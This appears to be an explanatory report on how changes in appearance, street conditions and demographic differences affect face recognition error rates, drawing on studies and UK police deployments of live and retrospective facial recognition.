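Long hair covers the ears, forehead and sides of the face. In the MORPH dataset, hair most often fills 40% to 50% of the cropped picture for white women and less than 20% for men. Most tests find that women are harder to match to their own photos and easier to confuse with each other, and hair explains part of both problems.

In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for the cause of these differences using three algorithms, including a commercial product from 2020. They blacked out the parts of the picture that rarely show a woman's face, then paired each woman's photo with a man's photo that showed nearly the same area of face. In the MORPH dataset, women's false non-match rate (FNMR) was then the same as men's or slightly lower.

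The remaining gap was in Asian-Celeb, a collection of web photos in which women wear much more makeup than men. Albiero and colleagues then selected photos so that equal shares of women and men wore makeup, leaving 7,820 photos of each sex. This narrowed the gap further but did not close it. Among white people in MORPH, where no gap remained, women's FNMR improved further.

This is good evidence that makeup raises women's FNMR, but it doesn't show how much one woman's score falls when she puts makeup on, because the experiment compares groups of photos and relies on software to detect makeup. Direct comparisons are old, and *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) cites research from before neural networks that found faces with light makeup easiest to recognise, then faces with none, then faces with heavy makeup. Grother names cosmetics as a cause of low same-person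 scores but gives no rate.

Albiero and colleagues found that equalising the visible face did not explain why photos of two different women are wrongly matched more often than photos of two different men. They suggested that women's faces are more alike to begin with, but they had not excluded men with beards. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) discarded photos of bald or bearded people and paired women and men whose hair covered nearly the same part of the picture.

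They measured the gap as d-prime, the distance between the average scores of women and men in standard deviations. A value of 0 means no gap. These are their results for ArcFace on MORPH photos:

| Scores | Before pairing | After pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Different people, Black | 0.509 | 0.129 |
| Different people, white | 0.246 | 0.185 |
| Same person, Black | 0.283 | 0.003 |
| Same person, white | 0.208 | 0.004 |

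Chance can't plausibly explain the fall from 0.509 to 0.129, because Bhatta and colleagues also drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size, which had an average gap of 0.503 with a standard deviation of 0.019. The evidence in the other rows is weaker. The balanced set for white people has only 684 photos of each sex, and few people appear in it twice, so there are few same-person pairs. Random subsets had an average same-person gap of 0.402 with a standard deviation of 0.252, so a value near zero is less than two standard deviations away. Bhatta and colleagues treat anything more than one standard deviation away as very unlikely to be chance, which is too low a threshold.

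Beards and hair therefore account for much of the false match gap among Black people in this collection and an uncertain share of it among white people. Hair and makeup together account for most of the gap in false non-match rate in mugshots. Neither study shows that the gap will disappear in practice, because people in a real gallery still differ in their hair.

### Tattoos and skin conditions

A facial tattoo adds dark lines and edges where the network normally processes bare skin. *Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) was the first study specifically of how facial tattoos affect face recognition. Photos of the same people with and without facial tattoos are scarce, and *Face Beneath the Ink* (2022) uses synthetic images to develop software that removes tattoos from a picture.

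There seem to be no published measurements of how skin conditions such as vitiligo, severe acne or rosacea affect face recognition. Small marks probably matter little, because few remain visible after the system shrinks the picture. A condition that changes the colour of large areas of skin could matter more.

### Cosmetic surgery

The research on surgery shows how fast findings about face recognition go out of date. In 2010 researchers published a database of 900 people, with one photo of each person before surgery and one after. Of these, 519 had local procedures, such as nose or eyelid surgery, and 381 had procedures on the whole face, such as facelifts. According to *A Survey on Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (2014), conventional software lost 25% to 30% of its accuracy at ranking the right person first. Commercial software did better but still missed many people. The best older product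 was 85.3% accurate, according to *Periocular biometrics* (2023).

Neural networks improved recognition after surgery. *Face Beneath the Ink* cites a later test, mostly on passport-quality photos, in which current systems, at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, verified people almost perfectly after various operations.

The largest recent measurement is in *Automated Assessment of Aesthetic Outcomes in Facial Plastic Surgery* (Varghaei, Abraham-Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), which used 7,160 photos of 1,259 patients from the public Instagram accounts of 12 surgeons. The procedures included nose surgery, facelifts, eyelid surgery and lip augmentation. At an FMR of 0.01%, AdaFace failed to match 0.4% of the before-and-after pairs. Among 366 patients who had only had nose surgery, it failed on 0.5%, or about two people.

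Those figures are probably close to a best case. Surgeons chose which patients to show and often photographed them the same way before and after, and some of the photos may be retouched. Varghaei and colleagues don't know how much time passed between the photos, so they can't separate swelling from lasting change. They also have no comparison group without surgery, so they can't tell how many of the failures the operations caused. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the old claim that a nose operation defeats face recognition.

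Studies of face recognition after surgery mostly cover cosmetic work, which surgeons do to improve a face while keeping the person recognizable. Jaw surgery and reconstruction after cancer, burns or an accident can change a face much more. One research collection holds CT scans of 72 patients from before and after jaw surgery, but face recognition at a door or on a street uses photos.

### Hormone therapy

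Hormone therapy changes the fat and skin across the whole face, and testosterone can add a beard. *Hormonal Therapy Changes Facial Features in Transgender Patients, Study Finds*, a summary by the International Society for Sexual Medicine, describes a Dutch study that found facial changes within the first year. The study had three-month results for 19 trans women and 14 trans men, and its researchers thought the changes might continue for at least a year. Even a photo taken early in treatment may therefore soon be out of date.

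The main test of face recognition across gender transition, *Investigating the Periocular-Based Face Recognition Across Gender Transformation* (2014), used more than 1.2 million frames from YouTube videos of 38 people, who had been on hormones for between several months and three years. According to *Periocular biometrics*, commercial face recognition products began to fail after only a few months of therapy, and the area around the eyes worked much better than the full face. After plastic surgery, by contrast, the eye area did worse than the full face (63.9% against 85.3%). Hormones probably change the eye area less than the cheeks and jaw.

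The dataset has about 32,000 nearly identical pictures per person on average, but only 38 people. The software was also older than the neural networks that overturned the findings on surgery, and current software may recognize people far better after hormone therapy. Nobody seems to have published a test that would settle this.

Researchers can't easily reuse the old data. Vice's *Facial Recognition Researcher Left a Trans Database Exposed for Years* reports that the team used the videos without the explicit permission of the people in them and left the full recordings in an unprotected Dropbox folder until 2021. A new test would need volunteers. Until someone runs one, an agency that compares a trans person's face with a photo from before therapy has no current error rate to rely on and may wrongly refuse them.

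### Weight, pregnancy, injury and facial difference

The numbers that a face recognition network computes from a photo, called a template, carry information about the person's weight, so the template will probably shift when weight changes. *Face-to-BMI* (2017) describes software that estimates body mass index from a photo. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the true values when it used features from a network trained to recognise faces, compared with 0.47 when it used features from a general image network.

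This evidence is only indirect. The correlation compares different people, and part of it may come from age or other traits that go along with weight. It doesn't measure how far a person's score falls after they lose 30 kilos. The photos could be used to test this directly, because they came from a Reddit forum where people post pictures from before and after a change in weight.

Pregnancy can cause swelling and darker patches of skin, and both usually fade. No one seems to have published a measurement of their effect on scores.

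Grother also names injury as a cause of low same-person scores but again gives no rate. A small scar probably matters as little as a small skin mark. A broken nose that healed crooked, the loss of an eye, facial paralysis after a stroke or severe burns matter more because they alter the large patterns that remain when the image is shrunk.

People born with a facial difference, such as a craniofacial condition, may still closely match their reference photo, but developers have probably trained the software on few faces like theirs. The detector may not find the face, or the system may refuse the photo at enrolment. The four error rates leave out these failures, so a system could score very well on them and still turn these people away. Anyone buying a system for a public service should also ask how often enrolment fails.

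### Several changes at once

People rarely change in only one way. Someone may be ten years older than in the reference photo, heavier, and newly bearded. In the invented example from the previous sections, same-person scores averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the threshold was 0.50. Suppose that ten years of ageing lowers the average by 0.08 and a new beard lowers it by another 0.08, close to the difference of 0.07 that Ozturk and colleagues measured:

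| Change since enrolment | Average same-person score | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.6% |
| Ageing or beard | 0.62 | 6.7% |
| Ageing and beard | 0.54 | 30.9% |

Each change alone adds about six percentage points to the error rate, but the two together add 30. Testing one change at a time on otherwise perfect photos will therefore understate errors among people who have changed in several ways. The example assumes that the two drops in similarity score add up, which is not always true. A mask hides a new beard, for instance, so the beard has little further effect while the mask is on.

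Albiero and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of two changes together. They accounted for the visible area of the face and then for makeup, and on the Asian-Celeb photos each step brought women's FNMR closer to men's. But they compared groups of photos, and no large test seems to have followed the same people through two changes, such as ageing and surgery. Deliberate disguise can also lower match scores, but the tests above concern ordinary changes in people who are not trying to avoid recognition.

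## Live watchlists: misses and false alerts in a crowd

Ageing or a new beard can make a wanted person harder to recognise from their custody photo, and a busy street adds to the difficulty. People turn their heads, look at their phones and walk behind one another, and the software must compare each face with thousands of photos within seconds. Tests of two systems that British police use show how much street conditions alone reduce accuracy, because the testers photographed everyone within a day or so of filming them.

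### From watchlist to deletion

Essex Police has used live facial recognition since summer 2024. To get a deployment approved, an officer must apply to a senior officer and justify every name on the watchlist. The list can include people wanted for crimes, people under court orders, and missing people at risk of harm. For serious offences it may cover suspects from a wide area, but for lesser ones it normally covers only the town where the cameras will be. Essex's lists hold about 2,000 photos. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) gives watchlist sizes of 14,874 to 18,800 for deployments in London.

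Custody photos on such a list may be as old as the person's last arrest. The Met's table gives the size of each list but not the age of its photos. Poor-quality photos tend to cause false alerts. Essex traced four false alerts to such images and worked with its supplier so that the software now rejects them automatically. But the cameras can't find a person whose photo was rejected unless the force has a better one.

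The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* describes a trial in Croydon, from October 2025 to March 2026, that used fixed cameras instead of vans. With either setup, the software works only in the zone of recognition, the part of the scene where faces are sharp and large enough. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) quotes American forensic guidance that face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. A phone photo taken at arm's length has many times more.

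Under Essex Police's written policy (2026), an operator at the screen and an officer on the street check each alert. Such checks can fail. South West Londoner reports that officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false alert, although he showed them several identity documents.

Essex Police deletes the watchlist within 24 hours and normally keeps ordinary CCTV footage for up to 31 days. Instantly deleting templates that don't match protects passers-by, but also removes the software's record of any wanted person it failed to recognise.

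### Two tests with the same video

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, first tested the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. In the *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), 405 volunteers walked past police cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff in July and August 2022. They were police cadets and extras from acting agencies, aged 12 to 76, and most walked past about ten times. Staff scanned a badge for each walk, so the testers knew who had passed and when, which police don't know about the people they are looking for.

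The testers then ran the saved video through the software with two different watchlists. One included the volunteers' photos, so a walk without a correct alert was a miss. The other left them out, so any alert for a volunteer was false. Both lists also held about 178,000 real custody photos, far more than any police list, because false alerts are too rare to count with a short one. The table gives the detection rate, which is the true positive identification rate (TPIR), and the false alert rate, which is the FPIR:

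| NEC threshold | Detection | False alerts, 178,000 photos (measured) | False alerts, 10,000 photos (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 1 in 3,700 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 1 in 7,000 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 1 in 6,000 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | fewer than 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.64 | 79% | none | fewer than 1 in 25,000 |

Summaries of this test usually report 89% detection and, at worst, one false alert per 6,000 people with a 10,000-photo list. Both figures are for NEC's default threshold of 0.60. The 89% also depends on looser settings for which faces the software processes. With these settings, the software detected more volunteers, but some of the extra faces were of poor quality and more likely to match a stranger. Even so, the results are much better than those for earlier versions of the software, which detected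 about 72% of people and raised a false alert for about one person in 1,000.

The estimates for shorter lists assume that the false alert rate is proportional to the number of photos, which is nearly true when false alerts are rare. Mansfield divided the measured rate of 0.30% by 17.8 to get 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000. For a list of 1,000, the rate would be about 1 in 60,000. Detection hardly changes with the length of the list, because a wanted person's score against their own photo is the same whoever else is on the list.

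For its second test, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), published in March, NPL ran the 2022 video through the software that Essex uses. Corsight's scores are on a different scale, so its threshold of 55 can't be compared with NEC's 0.60:

| Corsight threshold | Detection | False alerts, 1,800 photos (estimated) | 18,000 photos (estimated) | 180,000 photos (measured) |
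|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 830 | 1.20% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 0.52% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 5,700 | 0.17% |
| 60 | 86.7% | fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.05% |
| 63 | 83.1% | fewer than 1 in 100,000 | fewer than 1 in 20,000 | none |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 cut false alerts 24-fold and lowered the detection rate by only seven percentage points. National police guidance suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000. With an 18,000-photo list, Corsight would meet that target at every setting in the table except the lowest.

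The false alert rates are uncertain because they are based on few alerts and few people. NEC's rate of 1 in 6,000 comes from 12 false alerts involving seven volunteers, and Corsight's rate of 1 in 5,700 comes from seven false alerts involving three volunteers. NPL ignored alerts for the roughly 130,000 members of the public in the video because nobody knew who they were. Some volunteers set off more than one false alert, which suggests that someone who resembles a person on the list may set off an alert each time they walk past.

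### Pose, blur, light and crowding

The NEC test shows that street conditions cause many of the misses. The testers also took about 1,100 phone photos of the same volunteers and searched for them with the same algorithm. At a threshold of 0.66, all but five photos would have matched, and in those five, reflections in glasses or deep shadows hid the eyes. In the street video, at a slightly more lenient threshold of 0.64, the software missed the volunteers on 21% of their walks.

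Crowding lowered the detection rate. NEC's system detected 91% of volunteers when 70 or fewer people a minute were walking towards the camera, and 85% when there were more. On 16 July, the busiest day, it detected 91% of volunteers taller than 170 cm but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people hid them. Most volunteers under 21 were cadets who came that day, which helps explain why their detection rate was lower.

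Pose and distance also affect detection. In Cardiff, the cameras failed when the heat reached 33 °C, and police put up a replacement without the usual adjustments. Faces in its images were smaller and turned further from the camera, and detection dropped until the testers changed the settings to accept such faces. A busy force might not notice that a badly placed camera was missing people.

The tests provide less evidence about light and blur. All five days were bright and sunny, and some volunteers wore sunglasses or hats. Compression had visibly damaged parts of the saved video, which may have lowered detection. Essex's policy says performance can be affected by dim light, glare, rain and mist, and by people eating, smoking or looking down. NPL had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones, so faces in real crowds are probably harder to recognise.

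Conditions that suit one algorithm don't always suit another. On the Oxford Street video from 7 July, NEC detected 90% of volunteers and Corsight detected 84%, Corsight's lowest rate on any of its five days. A force that changes supplier therefore needs to test the new software with its own cameras.

### What same-day photos leave out

NPL took the volunteers' watchlist photos within a day or so of when they walked past the cameras. The photos were sharp, evenly lit and without glasses, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, against an average of 130 in the real custody photos. Mansfield says the study could not address the ageing of reference photos, and the Corsight test used the same material. The 89% is therefore the rate for people whose faces have not changed. The false alert rates apply better to older photos, because a stranger is no more likely to match an old photo than a recent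 one.

The NEC table allows a rough estimate of how much detection would fall when faces change. Raising the threshold has the same effect on detection as lowering every same-person score by the same amount. If changes in appearance took 0.08 off each same-person score, detection at a threshold of 0.56 would fall from 94% to 79%. Nobody seems to have published how many years of ageing it takes to lower NEC's scores that much.

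The invented example from earlier sections shows how the two problems combine. Same-person scores averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the threshold was 0.50. Suppose street conditions lower the average to 0.60 and a changed face lowers it by another 0.08:

| Conditions | Average same-person score | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Good photo, unchanged face | 0.70 | 0.6% |
| Good photo, changed face | 0.62 | 6.7% |
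| Street, unchanged face | 0.60 | 10.6% |
| Street, changed face | 0.52 | 40.1% |

The same change adds six percentage points to the misses in good photos and about 30 on the street, where detection falls from 89% to 60%. The street estimate is pessimistic because it treats every miss as a low score. If the camera had never captured the faces it missed, the change would cut detection only to about 83%. In both NPL tests, more than half of the misses at the usual threshold disappeared when the testers lowered it, so low scores were the larger cause.

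### A worked example: 60,000 passers-by

A false alert rate of 1 in 6,000 does not mean that only one alert in 6,000 is wrong. Suppose that 60,000 people walk past the cameras in a day and 12 of them are on a 10,000-photo watchlist. These numbers are invented, but the error rates are NPL's for NEC at a threshold of 0.60. The 59,988 people who are not on the list set off about 10 false alerts. The number of correct alerts depends on how many of the 12 the software detects:

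share of alerts that are correct = correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + false alerts)

| Detection | Correct alerts | People missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89%, recent photos | 10.7 | 1.3 | 10 | 52% |
| 60%, outdated photos | 7.2 | 4.8 | 10 | 42% |

Even with recent photos, about half the alerts point to the wrong person, because people who are not on the list outnumber those who are by about 5,000 to one. Outdated photos more than triple the number of listed people missed, but the operator sees 17 alerts instead of 21, a drop that could also happen on a quiet day.

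Lowering the threshold to 0.56 to find more of the 12 would produce about 39 false alerts. Even if the software then found all 12, fewer than a quarter of its alerts would be correct.

Shortening a watchlist raises the share of correct alerts if the force removes people who are unlikely to be in the town, which is a practical argument for Essex's local lists. Cutting the list at random to a tenth of its size would leave one false alert, but only about one listed person in the crowd, so the share of correct alerts would stay the same.

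### What police forces publish

Real deployments do much better than this example on false alerts:

| Police force and period | Faces scanned | False alerts | Faces per false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | over 300,000 |
| Metropolitan Police, 6 January to 16 October 2026 | about 4.65 million | 17 | about 274,000 |
| Essex Police, from April 2026 | 353,000 | 0 | none recorded |
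| British Transport Police, rail trial to September 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | over 500,000 |

The figures for the Met's first period come from BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, which adds that eight of the ten people falsely matched were Black. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests over the same year. In 2026, the force's 295 listed deployments produced 2,878 alerts, of which only 0.6% were false, compared with about half in the worked example.

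The gap has two causes. The Met now uses a threshold of 0.64, at which NPL saw no false alerts, and people on the watchlist turn up more often than the example assumes, with a correct alert for roughly every 1,600 faces. But if the Met still runs the version NPL tested, its detection rate with recent photos is nearer 79% than the 89% people usually quote.

The counts of true and false alerts depend partly on human judgement. Essex's policy lets an operator label an alert true or false by comparing the images, without anyone speaking to the person, and the Met's table has a separate column for true alerts that nobody confirmed. According to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, officers did not stop four of the ten people falsely matched in the first period and spoke briefly to the other six. Comparing the images therefore ruled out at most four of the ten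 matches.

Some published figures also contradict each other. Essex's web page reports four false alerts among more than 108,000 faces in 76 deployments, but 16 deployments listed on the same page add up to 281,344 faces. The page also treats a false alert rate of "less than 0.2%" as the same as fewer than one in 57,000. One in 57,000 is about 0.002%, and the two figures are NPL's results for watchlists of very different sizes.

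None of the counts include misses. A force can work out its false alert rate because almost everyone who walks past is not on the list, so the number of faces scanned is a good denominator. To work out its miss rate, it would need to know how many listed people walked past, but it knows only about those who set off an alert. The Met's roughly 2,860 correct alerts in 2026 could mean that 3,600 listed people passed and the cameras caught 79% of them, or that 4,800 passed and the cameras caught 60%. The published table would be the same in both cases, but the cameras would have missed about 760 people in the first and about 1,900 in the second.

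By June 2026, the British Transport Police trial at London stations had scanned over 330,000 faces, with no correct alerts and one false one, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that the finished trial cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests. If ten people on the watchlist had passed the cameras and the software had an even chance of detecting each one, the chance of missing all ten would have been less than 1 in 1,000. So either very few listed people passed or detection was very poor, and it's impossible to tell which from the counts.

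### Why Essex Police paused

Essex Police did measure its misses in the first half of 2025, when University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past the force's cameras during deployments in Chelmsford. At the force's threshold of 55, the system detected 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. False matches were very rare. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system was more likely to recognise Black participants than others, and men than women.

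Essex Police stopped using live facial recognition after its deployment of 26 August 2025. The reason became public in March 2026, when the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published an audit of the force. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says that Essex had identified "potential accuracy and bias risks". The ICO told the force to reduce those risks before it resumed, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

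Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says the force paused after receiving the Cambridge results and waited for NPL's, which came three months later. The Cambridge researchers suggested a threshold below 55 to reduce the difference between groups, but NPL found no statistically significant difference at 55. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, told the force that a threshold of 51 would find 1.7% more people but raise false alerts by 0.23%, and that this was not necessarily worth it.

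Taylor's increase of 0.23 percentage points matches NPL's figures for a list of 180,000 photos. With Essex's list of about 2,000, there would be roughly one extra false alert per 39,000 faces. Over the 16 deployments on the force's web page, which had 145 correct alerts, that would mean about seven more false alerts and about three more people found. The advice is sound, but both the benefit and the harm were small.

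The detection rates differed far more. The same company's software at the same threshold detected 89% of volunteers in NPL's test and about half of the actors in Cambridge's Chelmsford test. Detection differed by less than ten points across NPL's five days, so ordinary variation in weather and crowds probably doesn't explain the gap. The Cambridge actors presumably had recent photos too, which would rule out ageing. The remaining possible causes are the cameras, their placement, the settings and the way people walked, and neither study separates their effects. For Essex residents, the Cambridge figure is more relevant because it comes from the force's own cameras.

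Essex resumed deployments in April 2026 and kept the threshold at 55. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the company's count for the resumed deployments, which is 57 arrests and no false matches among 353,000 faces. The force says it will keep reviewing alerts and their outcomes, but those reviews can't show whether the cameras still miss half the watchlisted people who walk past. Its policy describes a better check, in which officers and staff join a "blue watchlist" and walk past the cameras during a deployment. If the force put ten-year-old photos of them on that list, it could also measure the effect of ageing.

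## Differences between demographic groups

At the same threshold, a face recognition system can make many more mistakes for some groups of people than for others. Testers call this gap a demographic differential and measure it between groups defined by sex, age, ethnicity or place of birth. The gaps in false non-matches and false matches have separate causes. Grother and colleagues reported that false non-matches varied between groups by a factor of about three, and false matches by a factor of up to a thousand.

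### Missed matches: dark skin and bad exposure

Bad exposure can cause missed matches, especially for people with dark skin. Dark skin reflects less light than fair skin, but shiny spots on the forehead or cheeks are bright on anyone, so a dark face has more contrast. Many cameras record brightness in only 256 steps, which is too few to cover that range. If the exposure suits the highlights, the rest of the face falls into the lowest few steps, and much of the shading around the eyes, nose and mouth disappears.

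The most accurate algorithms generally have the smallest gaps between groups. For one competitive American algorithm, the false non-match rate (FNMR) ranged from 0.16% to 0.54%, depending on country of birth. Women, Africans and African Americans tend to have higher rates. Grother and colleagues say photographers and camera makers are mostly responsible for fixing the problem. They also list children, very tall or short people and wheelchair users among those affected, presumably because a fixed camera photographs them at a bad angle.

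A threefold difference in such a small error rate matters more once faces change. In the invented example from earlier sections, same-person scores averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the threshold was 0.50. Suppose poorer photos lower the average for one group to 0.667. Its FNMR is then 1.8%, compared with 0.6% for everyone else. If ageing then lowers everyone's scores by 0.08, the two rates rise to 13.8% and 6.7%. The ratio between them falls from three to two, but the gap grows from about one percentage point to seven.

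### False matches: crowded templates

The gap in false matches remains even when every photo is sharp and well lit. Training pushes the templates of different people apart, but only for the kinds of people in the training photos. If a group is rare in those photos, the network doesn't learn the features that distinguish its members, and their templates end up close together. Two strangers from that group then get a higher similarity score than two strangers from a common group. The Federation of American Scientists gives the extreme example of a network whose training photos include only one Black person, which would probably associate dark skin with that individual.

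A little crowding can cause a lot of errors. In the invented example, scores between strangers averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The table gives the false match rate (FMR) for groups whose strangers score somewhat higher on average:

| Average score between strangers | FMR at a threshold of 0.50 | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 294,000 | – |
| 0.10 | 1 in 32,000 | 9 times |
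| 0.15 | 1 in 4,300 | 68 times |
| 0.20 | 1 in 740 | about 400 times |

The threshold lies far out in the tail of the strangers' curve, which falls so steeply there that a small shift multiplies the false matches. So a 400-fold difference in false matches doesn't mean the faces are 400 times as alike. Raising the threshold to 0.60 would bring the false match rate for the group in the third row back to 1 in 294,000, but would also raise the FNMR from 0.6% to 10.6%.

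The best evidence that training data matters is that the pattern of errors changes with the developer's location. Algorithms from East Asia do better on East Asian faces than Western algorithms do, and some Chinese algorithms have their lowest false match rates on East Asians. The faces are the same, so the difference must come from how the developers built the software.

Training data probably explains only part of the differences, because hair and beards account for some of the gap between women and men, and studies disagree about how much balanced data helps. Balance is also hard to achieve. BUPT-Balancedface, a public training set, has equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but the Asian and Indian faces are consistently larger in the pictures. Commercial developers rarely say what they train on, so outsiders usually can't check the data.

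### NIST's measurements since 2019

The 2018 study *Gender Shades* drew wide attention to bias in face software. It found that programs that guess a person's sex from a photo did much worse on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them, and press reports often confuse the two.

NIST published its first large demographic test of face recognition, covering 189 algorithms, in December 2019. In one-to-one comparisons, false match rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times as high as for white faces, while false non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap in false match rates between Asian and white faces.

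NIST still runs the test. It now uses over a million pairs of photos to measure false non-matches and over a billion to measure false matches, and it treats country of origin as a rough substitute for race. These are the results as of March 2025, as the Federation of American Scientists reports them:

| Comparison of false match rates | Algorithms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| West African women over 65 and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 | the top performer | 358 |
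| West Africans and Eastern Europeans | average of the top ten | 23 |
| Women and men | average of the top ten | 4.6 |
| People over 65 and people aged 20 to 35 | average of the top ten | 2.9 |

The top-performing algorithm's false match rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men and about one in 50 for West African women. A threshold that looks strict on average can therefore be very loose for some people.

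The ratios are uncertain because narrow groups have less data and dividing one noisy estimate by another adds noise. Differences in cameras between countries may also affect them, and a visa photo filed under the wrong name counts as a false match. But labelling mistakes can't plausibly explain a rate of one in 50, because one in 50 pairs of photos of supposedly different women would have to show the same woman.

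Brendan Klare of ROC, which develops and sells face recognition software, told the Federation of American Scientists that the difference between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. NIST's figures deserve more weight because Klare has a commercial interest and his figure comes from a private communication without published data. However, NIST's figures come from good photos, and nobody has a large collection of labelled surveillance images to test whether the ratios hold on the street.

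Some leading developers have greatly reduced the ratios of error rates between demographic groups since 2018, while others have not, and a few have increased them. Higher accuracy alone doesn't guarantee a smaller ratio.

### The algorithm behind the Police National Database

British police search recorded images against about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database, using an algorithm from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test that reused photos of 401 volunteers from the 2022 tests of live facial recognition. These included custody-style portraits, selfies, and phone and camera photos taken indoors and out. The gallery they were searched against held about 180,000 real custody photos from London, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups.

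NPL ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the gallery. Without a threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of them. It also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the gallery. The table gives the share of people correctly found (the TPIR) and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) by group:

| Threshold | Correctly found | FPIR, all | White | Asian | Black men | Black women |
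|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for all Black volunteers was 5.5%, about 140 times the rate for white volunteers. At 0.70 it was 51.0%, and the ratio fell to 4.4, but the gap grew from about five percentage points to 39. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the bias look smaller as a ratio but exposes far more Black and Asian people to false matches.

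The ratio of 140 is very uncertain. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, and a group's rate equals its standard error when a single volunteer accounts for all of the group's errors. One more white volunteer with a lookalike in the gallery could have halved the ratio. The gap is not in doubt, since the rate for Black women was 9.9% with a standard error of 2.6%.

People over 41 had the lowest FPIR, 0.1% at a threshold of 0.80, although NIST finds more false matches among older people. The makeup of the gallery probably explains much of this low rate. Only about a quarter of its photos showed people over 40, so an older volunteer had fewer people of a similar age to be confused with.

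Missed matches followed a different pattern. At a threshold of 0.90, the software found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. A single cause would not easily explain why Asian volunteers had the fewest misses but a high rate of false matches.

### Who ends up on the candidate list

A false match in a retrospective search harms the person in the database whose photo goes to an investigator, not the unknown person in the image. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, so the demographic mix of the people police search for also affects who comes under suspicion.

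NPL estimated the effect by weighting its searches to match arrests in England and Wales. The next table compares each group's share of those arrests with its share of the top-ranked strangers at a threshold of 0.70:

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrongly returned top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
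| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Some of this imbalance comes from the test gallery, which had equal numbers from each group. The real database presumably has many more white men. If its photos follow the arrest figures, it holds about 440 times as many white men and six times as many Black women as the test gallery. The chance of a false match grows with the number of similar people in the gallery, so the false match rate for white men would rise the most and the gap between groups would narrow.

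The false positive rate would also be higher for every group than in the test, because the real database is about 100 times larger. A threshold of 0.90 gave no false positives against 180,000 photos, but it could give some against 19 million.

### The threshold that police raised and lowered

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. Its documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning potential matches from 56% to 14%.

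At the 25,000 searches a month that police were running by late 2025, that would be about 10,500 fewer searches with a result. The figures don't show how many of the lost results showed strangers. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches, which suggests many did. But NPL's photos were sharp, and blurred CCTV images give much lower same-person scores, so a higher threshold would also remove many correct matches. Police could settle this by publishing how many results at each threshold led to a confirmed identification.

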